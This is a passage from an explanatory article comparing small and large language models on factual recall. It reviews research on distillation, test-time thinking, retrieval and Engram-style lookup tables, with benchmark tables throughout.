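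They also looked up the citation counts of the papers each model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The larger model therefore recalled less famous papers as well, which both the storage and crowding-out views predict.

The number of works on a topic is only a rough guide to how often a particular fact appears. Li found that for famous places and institutions, those with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73 percent of questions about names but only 47 percent of questions about founding or opening years. For the most obscure group, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Thousands of pages may name a well-known bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

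Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study of references, did poorly on rare topics. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with 32 published works. The paper estimates that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the 16 fitted models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. They suggest that scaling up is a very inefficient way to learn a topic this rare.

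### What could keep recall flat

The reference study pools models of different ages and does not test whether recall improved over time. Its scores for two models of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B, differed by up to 0.23. Qwen3 8B scored only 0.05 and invented most of its references. The first authors of its 236 references had only 62 different surnames, with a "Smith" among them in every topic.

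Size cannot explain that difference, so it must come from training, which complicates the storage view's explanation of Li's flat trend. Developers now train small models on far more text than they did in 2023, yet recall has hardly risen. This is evidence that capacity is limiting the models, since we might expect recall to have risen if they had plenty of unused room. But developers have also changed what they train on, and a larger share of mathematics, code and synthetic exercises could have cancelled out the benefit of more text.

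This second explanation seems at least partly right, since Lin and colleagues' Wikipedia study material more than tripled Llama 3.1 8B's SimpleQA score. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore hold many more of these facts than developers usually teach it. Li's trend shows that the methods that quickly improved reasoning did not improve recall to a similar degree.

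## What distillation passes on and what it leaves behind

Distillation is one of the methods that quickly raised small models' reasoning scores. In principle it could also pass on facts, because the teacher's outputs can include many that the student lacks. How many the student learns depends on its capacity and on what its training data covers.

If a teacher with 1 trillion parameters and a student with 8 billion store the same number of bits per parameter, the student has 0.8 percent as much room for facts. A better teacher may give a clearer training signal, which lets the student learn the same material from fewer examples, but the student's parameter count still limits how much it can store.

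Which facts a student model is exposed to depends on the form of distillation. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on web text is exposed to whatever facts that text contains. A student trained on the teacher's answers is exposed only to what the prompts elicited, so it can miss most of the teacher's knowledge even when it has plenty of spare capacity.

### How often a rare fact appears in a distillation set

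Suppose a developer collects 1 million answers from a teacher, each 1,000 tokens long, and the answers mention one fact every 50 tokens. The set has 1 billion tokens and 20 million mentions. If the mentions follow the 1/k pattern over a trillion facts, the k-th most common fact accounts for 1 / (28.2 × k) of them, so

expected appearances = 20,000,000 / (28.2 × k) ≈ 709,000 / k.

A pretraining text of 15 trillion tokens with the same density of facts has 15,000 times as many mentions:

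| Rank of the fact | Appearances in the teacher's answers | Appearances in the pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 709 | 10.6 million |
| 100,000 | 7 | 106,000 |
| 10 million | 0.07 | 1,060 |
| 1 billion | 0.0007 | 11 |

The fact at rank 10 million has about a 7 percent chance of appearing at least once in the teacher's answers. About 7,000 facts appear in those answers 100 times or more, compared with about 106 million in the pretraining text. The student must therefore get almost all of its knowledge of rare facts from its own pretraining.

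A developer can improve coverage by asking the teacher about chosen subjects, but somebody has to think of the questions, and most of the questions GPT-5 wrote for Li were easy.

### Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT

Developers ran into the coverage problem soon after ChatGPT's release, when many tried to copy it cheaply. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

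But the students' scores fell on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge with answers in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20 percent before this training to 15 percent after it, and the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 17 to 10 percent. ChatGPT, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, scored 31 percent. The students had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a student also did so 13 percent of the time before training and 81 percent after.

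The researchers then had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in the test. When the two models were trained on these instead, their scores rose to 27 and 22 percent. So few short answers cannot contain many of the facts needed for the test, so the models probably already stored most of them and learned to state them briefly. This fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract what it learned in pretraining. They also suspect that the earlier drop in scores came from a mismatch between chatty training data and the test, which makes the drop weak evidence that the students forgot anything.

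### What a better teacher can improve

Matching the teacher's probabilities on a large body of text avoids the need to choose prompts. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this form of distillation with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on a part of the text the teacher had not trained on. Some experiments varied the student's size and data with the teacher fixed, and others varied the teacher with the student fixed.

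The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on real text to within about 1 percent:

L_S = L_T + F × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ,

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor F reflects how hard this student finds it to copy this teacher:

F = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d × L_own))^(1/f)]^(−c × f).

L_own is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants. As in ordinary training, more data cannot remove the A / N^α term.

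The teacher's size does not appear in the formula because it matters only through the teacher's loss. Lowering that loss reduces the first term but increases F. Suppose a teacher with a loss of 2.4 produces a student whose loss is 0.15 higher, at 2.55. With a better teacher, at 2.2, the difference is 0.25 and the student's loss is 2.45. With a still better one, at 2.1, the difference is 0.40 and the student's loss is 2.50, which is worse than with the middle teacher. Busbridge and colleagues call this effect the capacity gap, although they attribute it to the student's ability to learn as well as to its size.

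The formula is an approximation. It always predicts that a student will do worse than its teacher, but some students in these experiments did better. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also reports students that outscored their teachers on most benchmarks, so a teacher's ability doesn't strictly limit its student's.

Distillation produces a better model than ordinary training when a teacher already exists and the student's training budget is modest. With enough text or computation, ordinary training catches up, and Busbridge and colleagues found no case in which distillation reached a lower loss once both methods had all the data they could use. If the developer must also train the teacher and needs only one student, ordinary training produces the better model.

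These results support the capacity argument only for average loss, which a single rare fact barely changes. Recall tests are needed to tell whether the student has learned such a fact.

### Students, teachers and undistilled models on the same tests

The French company Mistral published scores for a teacher model and three students. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team pruned the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 by removing whole layers and narrowing the rest. The team trained the smaller network to match the original's probabilities, then pruned it again to make the next size down.

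*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests distillation itself more cleanly. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model keeps learning to predict text, but from a smaller, better selection. The researchers started with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained copies of it on 60 billion more. One copy learned only from the text, while others also learned from a larger OLMo 2 model's probabilities, which carried half the weight in the version described below.

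The table gives percentage scores on two tests of recall, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and one test of mathematics, MATH. The two groups of researchers ran the tests differently, so the OLMo rows can be compared only with one another.

| Model | Parameters | Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | Teacher | 79.3 | 34.4 | 55.8 |
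| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | Pruned and distilled | 74.9 | 29.9 | 67.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 billion | Pruned and distilled | 68.1 | 25.8 | 62.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 billion | Pruned and distilled | 59.2 | 21.9 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 14 billion | Use of distillation not stated | 70.3 | – | 62.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8 billion | Use of distillation not stated | 63.9 | – | 57.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 billion | Use of distillation not stated | 53.0 | – | 40.5 |
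| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | Distilled, teacher undisclosed | 78.8 | – | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | Distilled, teacher undisclosed | 64.0 | – | 29.4 |
| OLMo 2, after mid-training | 1 billion | Ordinary | 56.7 | 25.5 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2, after mid-training | 1 billion | Distilled from 7 billion | 53.9 | 24.7 | 7.6 |
| OLMo 2, after post-training | 1 billion | Ordinary | 53.3 | 21.6 | 12.6 |
| OLMo 2, after post-training | 1 billion | Distilled from 7 billion | 51.9 | 22.2 | 18.0 |

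All three Ministral students beat their teacher on MATH but recalled fewer facts. The smallest scored 4 points higher on MATH and 20 points lower on TriviaQA. Distillation may not explain the whole gain in mathematics, because the students also trained on a further 1 to 3 trillion tokens of text.

Another Mistral experiment separates the teacher's skill from its knowledge. Liu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter student with either the original teacher or a post-trained version of it. The post-trained teacher produced a student that was much better at mathematics and code, but TriviaQA scores hardly changed. We would expect this, because the two teachers were the same size and had learned most of their facts in the same pretraining.

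They also tried Mistral Medium 3, a stronger model of undisclosed size, as the teacher for the 14-billion-parameter student. In pretraining, it gave worse results than Mistral Small 3.1, as expected from the capacity gap, but in post-training the students benefited from a stronger teacher.

In the OLMo 2 comparison, the distilled copy did better at mathematics but had slightly worse recall after mid-training. It averaged 29.0 percent over TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, compared with 30.3 percent for the ordinary copy. After both copies went through the same post-training, the gap nearly closed, at 27.4 and 27.5 percent, partly because the ordinary copy lost more recall.

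The effect of distillation also depends on the stage of training. When He and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. Distillation can thus help a student learn facts early in training, when it doesn't yet know the common ones.

### Why a teacher helps less with rare facts

He and colleagues trace this pattern to the teacher's confidence. Teachers are usually more certain about the next token in a worked calculation than in general web text, and they are most certain about facts that students learn early. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67 percent of the fifth of facts about which the teacher was most certain, and 5 percent of the fifth about which the teacher was least certain. The teacher therefore gave weak guidance on most of what the student still had to learn.

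The loss function shows why weak guidance slows learning. Let p be the probability that the student gives to the correct next token, and q the probability that the teacher gives it. In ordinary training, each example raises the student's score for that token by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the teacher's probabilities carry half the weight, this becomes

(1 − p) − ½ × (1 − q).

If the student gives the year a small town was founded a probability of p = 0.01 and the teacher gives it q = 0.04, the push is 0.99 in ordinary training and 0.51 in distillation, about half as much. For a step in a calculation with p = 0.5 and q = 0.95, the push is almost the same, at 0.50 in ordinary training and 0.475 in distillation. If the student learned from the teacher alone, the push would be q − p, and training would stop raising the year's probability once it reached 4 percent. He and colleagues measured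 the same weakening in their models, where the push was about half as strong as in ordinary training on the facts the teacher was least certain about.

They then had the student learn from the teacher only on the 20 percent of tokens where the teacher was most certain, and from the text alone on the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the average reasoning score after mid-training was 44.7 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for ordinary training, while average recall was only 1 point lower. After post-training, this student's recall was slightly better than the ordinary model's. Much of the loss of facts therefore comes from the way developers usually distil and can be avoided.

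Students also reproduce little of the text their teachers have memorized. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher and two 1.4-billion-parameter models on a million web passages. One small model learned from the text and the other from the teacher's probabilities on it. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50.

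The teacher reproduced 0.33 percent of the passages from memory, the ordinary small model 0.17 percent and the student 0.07 percent. The student nevertheless predicted unseen text slightly better than the ordinary model. Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not, the student reproduced 18. Students trained on text the teacher wrote reproduced 2.7 times as many such passages, which is still few. Reciting a passage is a stricter test than stating a fact from it, so these figures do not measure how many facts the students lost.

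### Skills that small students fail to learn

Reasoning does not always transfer well either. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long solutions, with much checking and backtracking, to training on short ones. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows the average percentage scores of some of the Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics tests.

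| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students learned more from short solutions and from the small teacher, while the larger ones learned more from long solutions and the large teacher. Li and colleagues call this the "small model learnability gap". Mixing the two kinds of material helped. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 45.9 percent, better than with either kind alone. A similar mix of answers from the large and small teachers gave 45.8 percent. A Llama model of the same size gained less, rising from 33.1 percent with short solutions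 to 35.1 percent with the mixture.

The gap was also smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, so the researchers suggested that small students lack the subject knowledge needed to follow a strong teacher. If so, missing knowledge can limit the transfer of skill. Much more extensive training can overcome the gap, however, as it did for Xu and colleagues' VibeThinker, which also has 3 billion parameters.

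*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also suggests that knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. A student model distilled by DeepSeek improved on problems of every difficulty, including those its base model almost never solved. Distillation that supplied reasoning without new knowledge mostly helped with easier problems, and often made performance on the hardest ones worse.

Even when students improve, they don't necessarily reason like their teachers. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 10.4 points higher in mathematics after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 0.2 points higher.

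On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, students' accuracy had almost no correlation (0.01) with how closely their written reasoning resembled their teacher's. Comparing the reasoning by meaning gave nearly the same ranking as comparing it by shared wording, so paraphrasing is unlikely to explain the result. The teacher's accuracy also had little bearing on how much its students gained. Whether the teacher had been fine-tuned for the type of task mattered more, since a teacher that had not been could lower a student's score by as much as 40 percent.

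Heavy pruning can remove skills that later distillation fails to restore. NVIDIA removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and distilled the result on 94 billion tokens. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this model, after some further fine-tuning, scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the original's score, and only a third of the original's score on a test of short programs. The pruning method matters, since NVIDIA's own account, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), reports better results from narrowing the layers than from removing them.

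### Do distilled models know less than others of their size?

The evidence so far gives little reason to think that distilled models lose much more knowledge than their smaller size would explain. The distilled Ministral models answered more TriviaQA questions correctly than Qwen 3 models of similar size, after training on less than a tenth as much text, although they also inherited parameters from a fully trained parent. Gemma 3 12B, which is also distilled, scored within a point of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter teacher.

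Gemma 3 models also scored about as well as their size predicts on Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes. This suggests that they hold about as much knowledge as other open models of their size, though the comparison isn't limited to undistilled models because developers often don't say whether they used distillation.

Some students lose a little factual accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares four students of 8 to 70 billion parameters with the Qwen and Llama models they started from. DeepSeek had trained the students on answers from its 671-billion-parameter R1. On average, their accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA fell, though the largest student's rose from 74.1 to 75.2 percent on TriviaQA. Training on a much larger teacher's answers had not given them its knowledge, as we would expect if the prompts drew out few of the facts in these tests.

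None of these comparisons tests practical know-how, and TriviaQA contains few of the rarest facts. SimpleQA covers more obscure facts, but the 1-billion-parameter OLMo students answered only about 8 percent of its questions correctly, so a difference would be hard to detect. A distilled model could therefore lack more rare knowledge than these scores indicate.

A distilled model's strong reasoning can also make the gap in its knowledge seem unusual. A user who sees Ministral 3 3B outscore a 24-billion-parameter model in mathematics may expect it to know as much as the larger one, but its recall is closer to that of Qwen 3 4B.

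## Can longer reasoning or search replace stored knowledge?

Some small models reason almost as well as much larger ones, so they might use reasoning to make up for the facts they lack. Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. Li asked 30 models his obscure questions with this mode on and off. Thinking raised the average score by 2.3 points, about as much as making a model 1.4 times larger would on his fitted line.

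Thinking raised the scores of 18 of the 30 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, at 17.3 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0. Li attributes the losses largely to models refusing more questions when they think. The gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4, the middle of his obscurity scale, and disappeared in tier 7, the most obscure. We would expect this pattern if thinking helps a model recall facts it has stored but cannot supply facts it never stored.

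### Why thinking longer soon stops helping

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) give a theoretical reason for this limit. They consider facts that can't be inferred from the question, such as a stranger's birthday. A model produces its reasoning from the question and its own parameters, so the reasoning cannot add information about the answer that is missing from both. If the parameters only narrow a founding year to eight equally likely candidates, the model has a one-in-eight chance of naming the right one, however long it reasons.

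They also tested 14 reasoning models without search and varied how long each thought. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro became consistently more accurate, because the shortest limits had cut off their reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. Turning thinking on could still help, even though making it longer added little.

Longer thinking also led some models to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning grew longer. About 95 percent of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. In one wrong answer, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with invented supporting details.

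### Thinking about 791,060 rare facts

In a much larger test, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*) drew 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and wrote a question about each in Arabic and in English. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered every question eight times. The researchers called a fact known if at least 75 percent of a model's answers were right, weak if at least 25 percent were, and unknown otherwise. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 percent of the facts were unknown.

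The table shows the percentage of facts that two Gemma-4 models and gpt-oss-120B got right. The gpt-oss figures come from a sample of about 150,000 facts.

| Model | Average reasoning, in tokens | Known in Arabic | Known in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B, thinking off | 0 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4 12B, thinking on | about 1,000 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-4 31B, thinking off | 0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |
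| gpt-oss-120B, low effort | 73 | 11.5 | 21.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium effort | 359 | 14.6 | 23.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 1,420 | 16.1 | 22.9 |

Thinking raised the smaller Gemma model's score in Arabic by 2.5 points, while a model 2.6 times larger scored 6.4 points higher without thinking. For gpt-oss-120B, most of the benefit of thinking came from the first few hundred tokens.

In two of the three models that Aijaz and colleagues tested with thinking on, the reasoning was also about twice as long for unknown facts. In all three, at least 98.8 percent of the reasoning on unknown facts ended in a wrong answer. This figure is high partly by definition, because a fact counts as unknown only when fewer than a quarter of the answers are right. The comparisons in the table are therefore better evidence that thinking recovers few rare facts.

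### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A wrong answer does not prove that a fact is missing from a model's parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not recall. They built tests for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

For example, to test whether a model has stored the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers give it the text of an article up to the point where the answer would appear. Without thinking, the model completes the sentence in one task and answers a question about it in another. To test recall, the researchers remove the article and ask four questions, two about the venue and two about the band. The model attempts each task and question eight times. A fact counts as stored if most attempts at either storage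 task succeed, and as known if most attempts at each of the four questions succeed.

Storage depended heavily on model size. Gemma-3 1B stored 15 percent of the facts and Gemma-3 27B stored 77 percent. Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, whose developers have not disclosed their sizes, stored 95 to 98 percent. These models still failed the recall test on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and on 11 to 12 percent with thinking.

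The leading models' main difficulty with rare facts was recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 85 percent of the popular facts it had stored but only 63 percent of the rare ones. Thinking helped most with rare facts. It let the models trained to think recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 percent of those they had not stored.

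Calderon and colleagues' definitions make the gap between storage and recall look wide, because storage requires success on one of two tasks, while recall requires success on four of four. The article text, typically about 100 words, may also help a model guess the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied why thinking helps models recall facts that need no working out. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent with the repeated sentence. The extra computation therefore helps even when the text is meaningless, though the benefit began to fall after about 2,000 tokens.

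The rest of the gain comes largely from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking on questions the model could answer in at least one of many attempts. However, reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer. Better training may help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach models to recall more of their stored knowledge.

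### Do these findings conflict?

The two studies mostly concern different models and different facts. Calderon and colleagues found a recall problem in leading commercial models tested on fairly prominent facts. Aijaz and colleagues tested open models on facts that many training texts hardly mention. For a small model, recall is the lesser problem even on Calderon's test, because Gemma-3 1B would still lack 85 percent of the tested facts if it could perfectly recall everything it had stored.

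Li's results fit this explanation. Models can recall easy facts without thinking and have not stored the hardest ones, so thinking helps most with facts of intermediate difficulty. The difficulty at which it helps most should depend on the model's size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5 percent on tier 6 without thinking and 46.4 percent with it, although most models' gains had shrunk by that tier.

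Researchers disagree about how to interpret an unknown fact. Aijaz and colleagues argue that their unknown facts are missing from the parameters, because for 91 to 98 percent of them, none of eight attempts contained the right answer. But Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had stored facts that they failed to produce even after many more attempts. Testing the Arabic facts with the original article text, as Calderon and colleagues did with theirs, would show how many the models had stored. A user who asks an ordinary question gets the same result either way.

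### Small models with search

Search can supply information that a model's parameters lack, so Zhao and colleagues' limit does not apply to it. As Li recounts, Mallen and colleagues had shown by 2023 that retrieval could succeed on less popular facts where a model's memory failed.

With an ideal search, a small model could beat a large one working from memory. Aijaz and colleagues simulated a system that searches whenever Gemma-4 12B gets its first answer to one of their questions wrong. The system scored 87 percent in Arabic, compared with 24 percent for gpt-oss-120B at high effort without search. The 87 percent is an upper limit, because the simulation assumed an ideal search and used the answer key to decide when to search.

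Ordinary search results can make a small model worse. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters passages from Wikipedia along with each question. Without any passages, Qwen2.5 7B answered 18.5 percent of the questions correctly. When it received search results, it answered 8.0 percent of the questions it had previously got wrong, but lost 51.2 percent of those it had got right. The net change, in percentage points, was

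0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0.

If the model had searched only when it lacked the answer, it would have kept the gain of 6.5 points and avoided the loss.

The search results were poor because the collection held only about 2 percent of English Wikipedia. The top five passages contained the answer for 16 percent of questions. Pandey therefore also tested passages guaranteed to contain the answer, but the 7-billion-parameter model got only 14.6 percent of the questions whose answers it did not know right. Pandey concludes that small models fail to use what they retrieve.

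The guarantee was weak, however, because it required only that the words of the answer appear somewhere in the passage. A passage about a hotel in Paris could count for a question about a treaty signed there. Such passages existed for 76 percent of the questions, far more than we would expect 2 percent of Wikipedia to answer, so in many cases the model may have been right to ignore the passage. Most of the models also ran in 4-bit form, and the scoring required an exact match. The experiment gives better evidence that irrelevant passages distract small models. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran at 16-bit precision, fell from 24.0 to 17.5 percent on 200 questions when it received search results. Telling Qwen2.5 3B that it could ignore the passages hardly helped.

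*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports better results from a system that is designed around small models and chooses a search method to suit each task. On questions about research papers that required answers with citations, small models came close to larger systems. Larger models were still better at complex reasoning and in unfamiliar fields, and long, noisy search results hurt small models more.

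### Where search fails

A model first has to detect that it lacks a fact. Without search or thinking, Gemma-4 12B answered 90 percent of the Arabic questions wrong and declined only about 1 percent. Yet Aijaz and colleagues could usually distinguish what it knew from what it didn't by training a simple classifier on the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Given one fact that the model knew and one that it did not, the classifier told them apart 92 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 89 percent for Gemma-4 31B.

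A developer could use such a classifier to trigger a search. But the researchers tested it only on clear cases, and each question named the fact the model needed. A request to write code, such as the one involving a library that silently drops rows, rarely names the fact the model needs.

Even when an error is obvious, the model has to work out what to search for. Suppose a website shows some users' birthdays a day early. JavaScript reads a date without a time as midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, when it is still the previous day in New York. A programmer who suspects time zones can find the explanation with one search, but a search for "wrong birthday" may not lead there. Choosing the right search terms therefore requires nearly the same knowledge that the search was supposed to replace.

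Search can also return a convincing record about the wrong thing. Li looked up researchers' citation counts in OpenAlex, a bibliographic database, to see why models recognise some researchers and not others. Some computer scientists appeared to be highly cited but almost unknown to the models. The citations actually belonged to people with the same names in chemistry, atmospheric science or medicine. A person who knew the field might have been suspicious of a little-known computer scientist with 46,000 citations, but a model with only the database entry would have less reason to doubt it.

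Badhe and colleagues count tacit knowledge, the skills that practitioners have but seldom write down, as part of the long tail. From thousands of programs, a large model may learn that experienced users call one function before another, even if no manual explains why. A search that returns five pages will not reveal that pattern. The retrieval tests above measure only recall of facts, so they cannot show how much tacit knowledge matters.

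### Keeping facts in a separate store

Developers have also tried to separate facts from the rest of the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier approaches. One of them, memory layers, adds large tables of learned entries to the network and uses only a few entries for each token. This increases capacity with little extra computation, but the entries are still parameters, so the model's total size grows.

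Other designs, such as REALM, RETRO and PlugLM, connect the model to an external database, which developers can update without retraining it. RETRO could match GPT-3 at predicting text with far fewer parameters, but that count leaves out its database, so the design moved information there without reducing total storage.

Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University developed a newer kind of table called Engram. An ordinary model needs several layers to connect the tokens in "Diana, Princess of Wales" to one person. Engram looks up short phrases directly. At each position, it looks up the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization. With about 100,000 distinct tokens, there are around 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, too many for each to have its own row. A hash function, which is a fixed formula, therefore assigns each sequence to a row, and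 some sequences have to share one. To reduce mix-ups, Engram uses eight different hash functions for each length and joins the 16 resulting rows.

The same phrase can mean different things in different contexts, so the model then computes a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(h · k / √d).

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at that position, k is a list of numbers computed from the retrieved rows, and d is the length of each list. The symbol σ is the S-shaped curve from the study of scholarly references. The model first scales the numbers in both lists to a standard size. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate before adding it to its internal state. If the information does not fit the context, the gate is close to 0 and the information has little effect.

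Cheng and colleagues trained four models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. The table gives their scores in percent. Many PopQA questions are about little-known subjects.

| Model | Total parameters | Engram parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1 billion | 0 | 33.0 | 15.1 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 26.7 billion | 0 | 48.8 | 19.2 | 57.4 | 50.9 |
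| With Engram | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 50.7 | 19.4 | 60.4 | 55.9 |
| With larger Engram | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 51.8 | 21.2 | 60.6 | 57.5 |

At the same total size, Engram improved recall only slightly, by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, but improved reasoning more, by 5.0 points on BBH. Cheng and colleagues think that looking up phrases frees the early layers for other work. In smaller experiments, the model did best when the lookup table had 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Giving the table most of them made the model worse, because too few experts remained for computation.

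The larger table made the whole model 48 percent bigger and added 1.1 points on TriviaQA. In the T5 models, each tenfold increase in size added about 12 points, and at that rate ordinary growth of 48 percent would have added about 2. The researchers believe the larger model needed more training, so the 1.1-point gain may understate its potential. Still, these results give no evidence that Engram stores many more facts per parameter than an ordinary network.

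The model comes to depend on the table for facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the model kept 29 percent of its original performance on TriviaQA and 81 to 93 percent on reading tests. Part of the drop may come from the disruption of removing something the model was trained to use. Still, the contrast supports one part of the look-it-up view, that reading a supplied text needs much less stored knowledge than answering from memory.

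Engram's main practical advantage is that its table can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on a graphics processor. The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so the computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters this way, and it slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8 percent. A small network could therefore use a table this large, but the computer would still need about 200 gigabytes to store it at 16 bits per parameter.

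Developers have begun to release models with such tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies two of them, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the DeepSeek model has 552 billion parameters plus 196 billion in the Engram table. The model scored 42.3 percent on the corrected version of SimpleQA before post-training. Two earlier DeepSeek models without Engram, one with 284 billion parameters and one with 1.6 trillion, scored 30.1 percent and 55.2 percent respectively.

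These scores allow a rough estimate of how much the table contributes. A line through the scores of the two earlier models, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 39.7 percent for the 552 billion parameters outside the table and 44.2 percent for the full 748 billion. The actual score matches the line's prediction for an ordinary DeepSeek model with about 660 billion parameters. By this estimate, a parameter in the table adds about half as much factual recall as one elsewhere. The estimate is weak because the line rests on only two models, and the new model also had different training data and other design changes.

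DeepSeek describes the new model's world knowledge as comparable to the 1.6-trillion-parameter model's. Their scores on MMLU-Pro are comparable (74.1 and 73.5 percent), but the larger model was 13 points ahead on obscure facts. After post-training, the new model matched leading closed models on standard agent tests, but DeepSeek says it still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

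## Does planning need the large model more than execution does?

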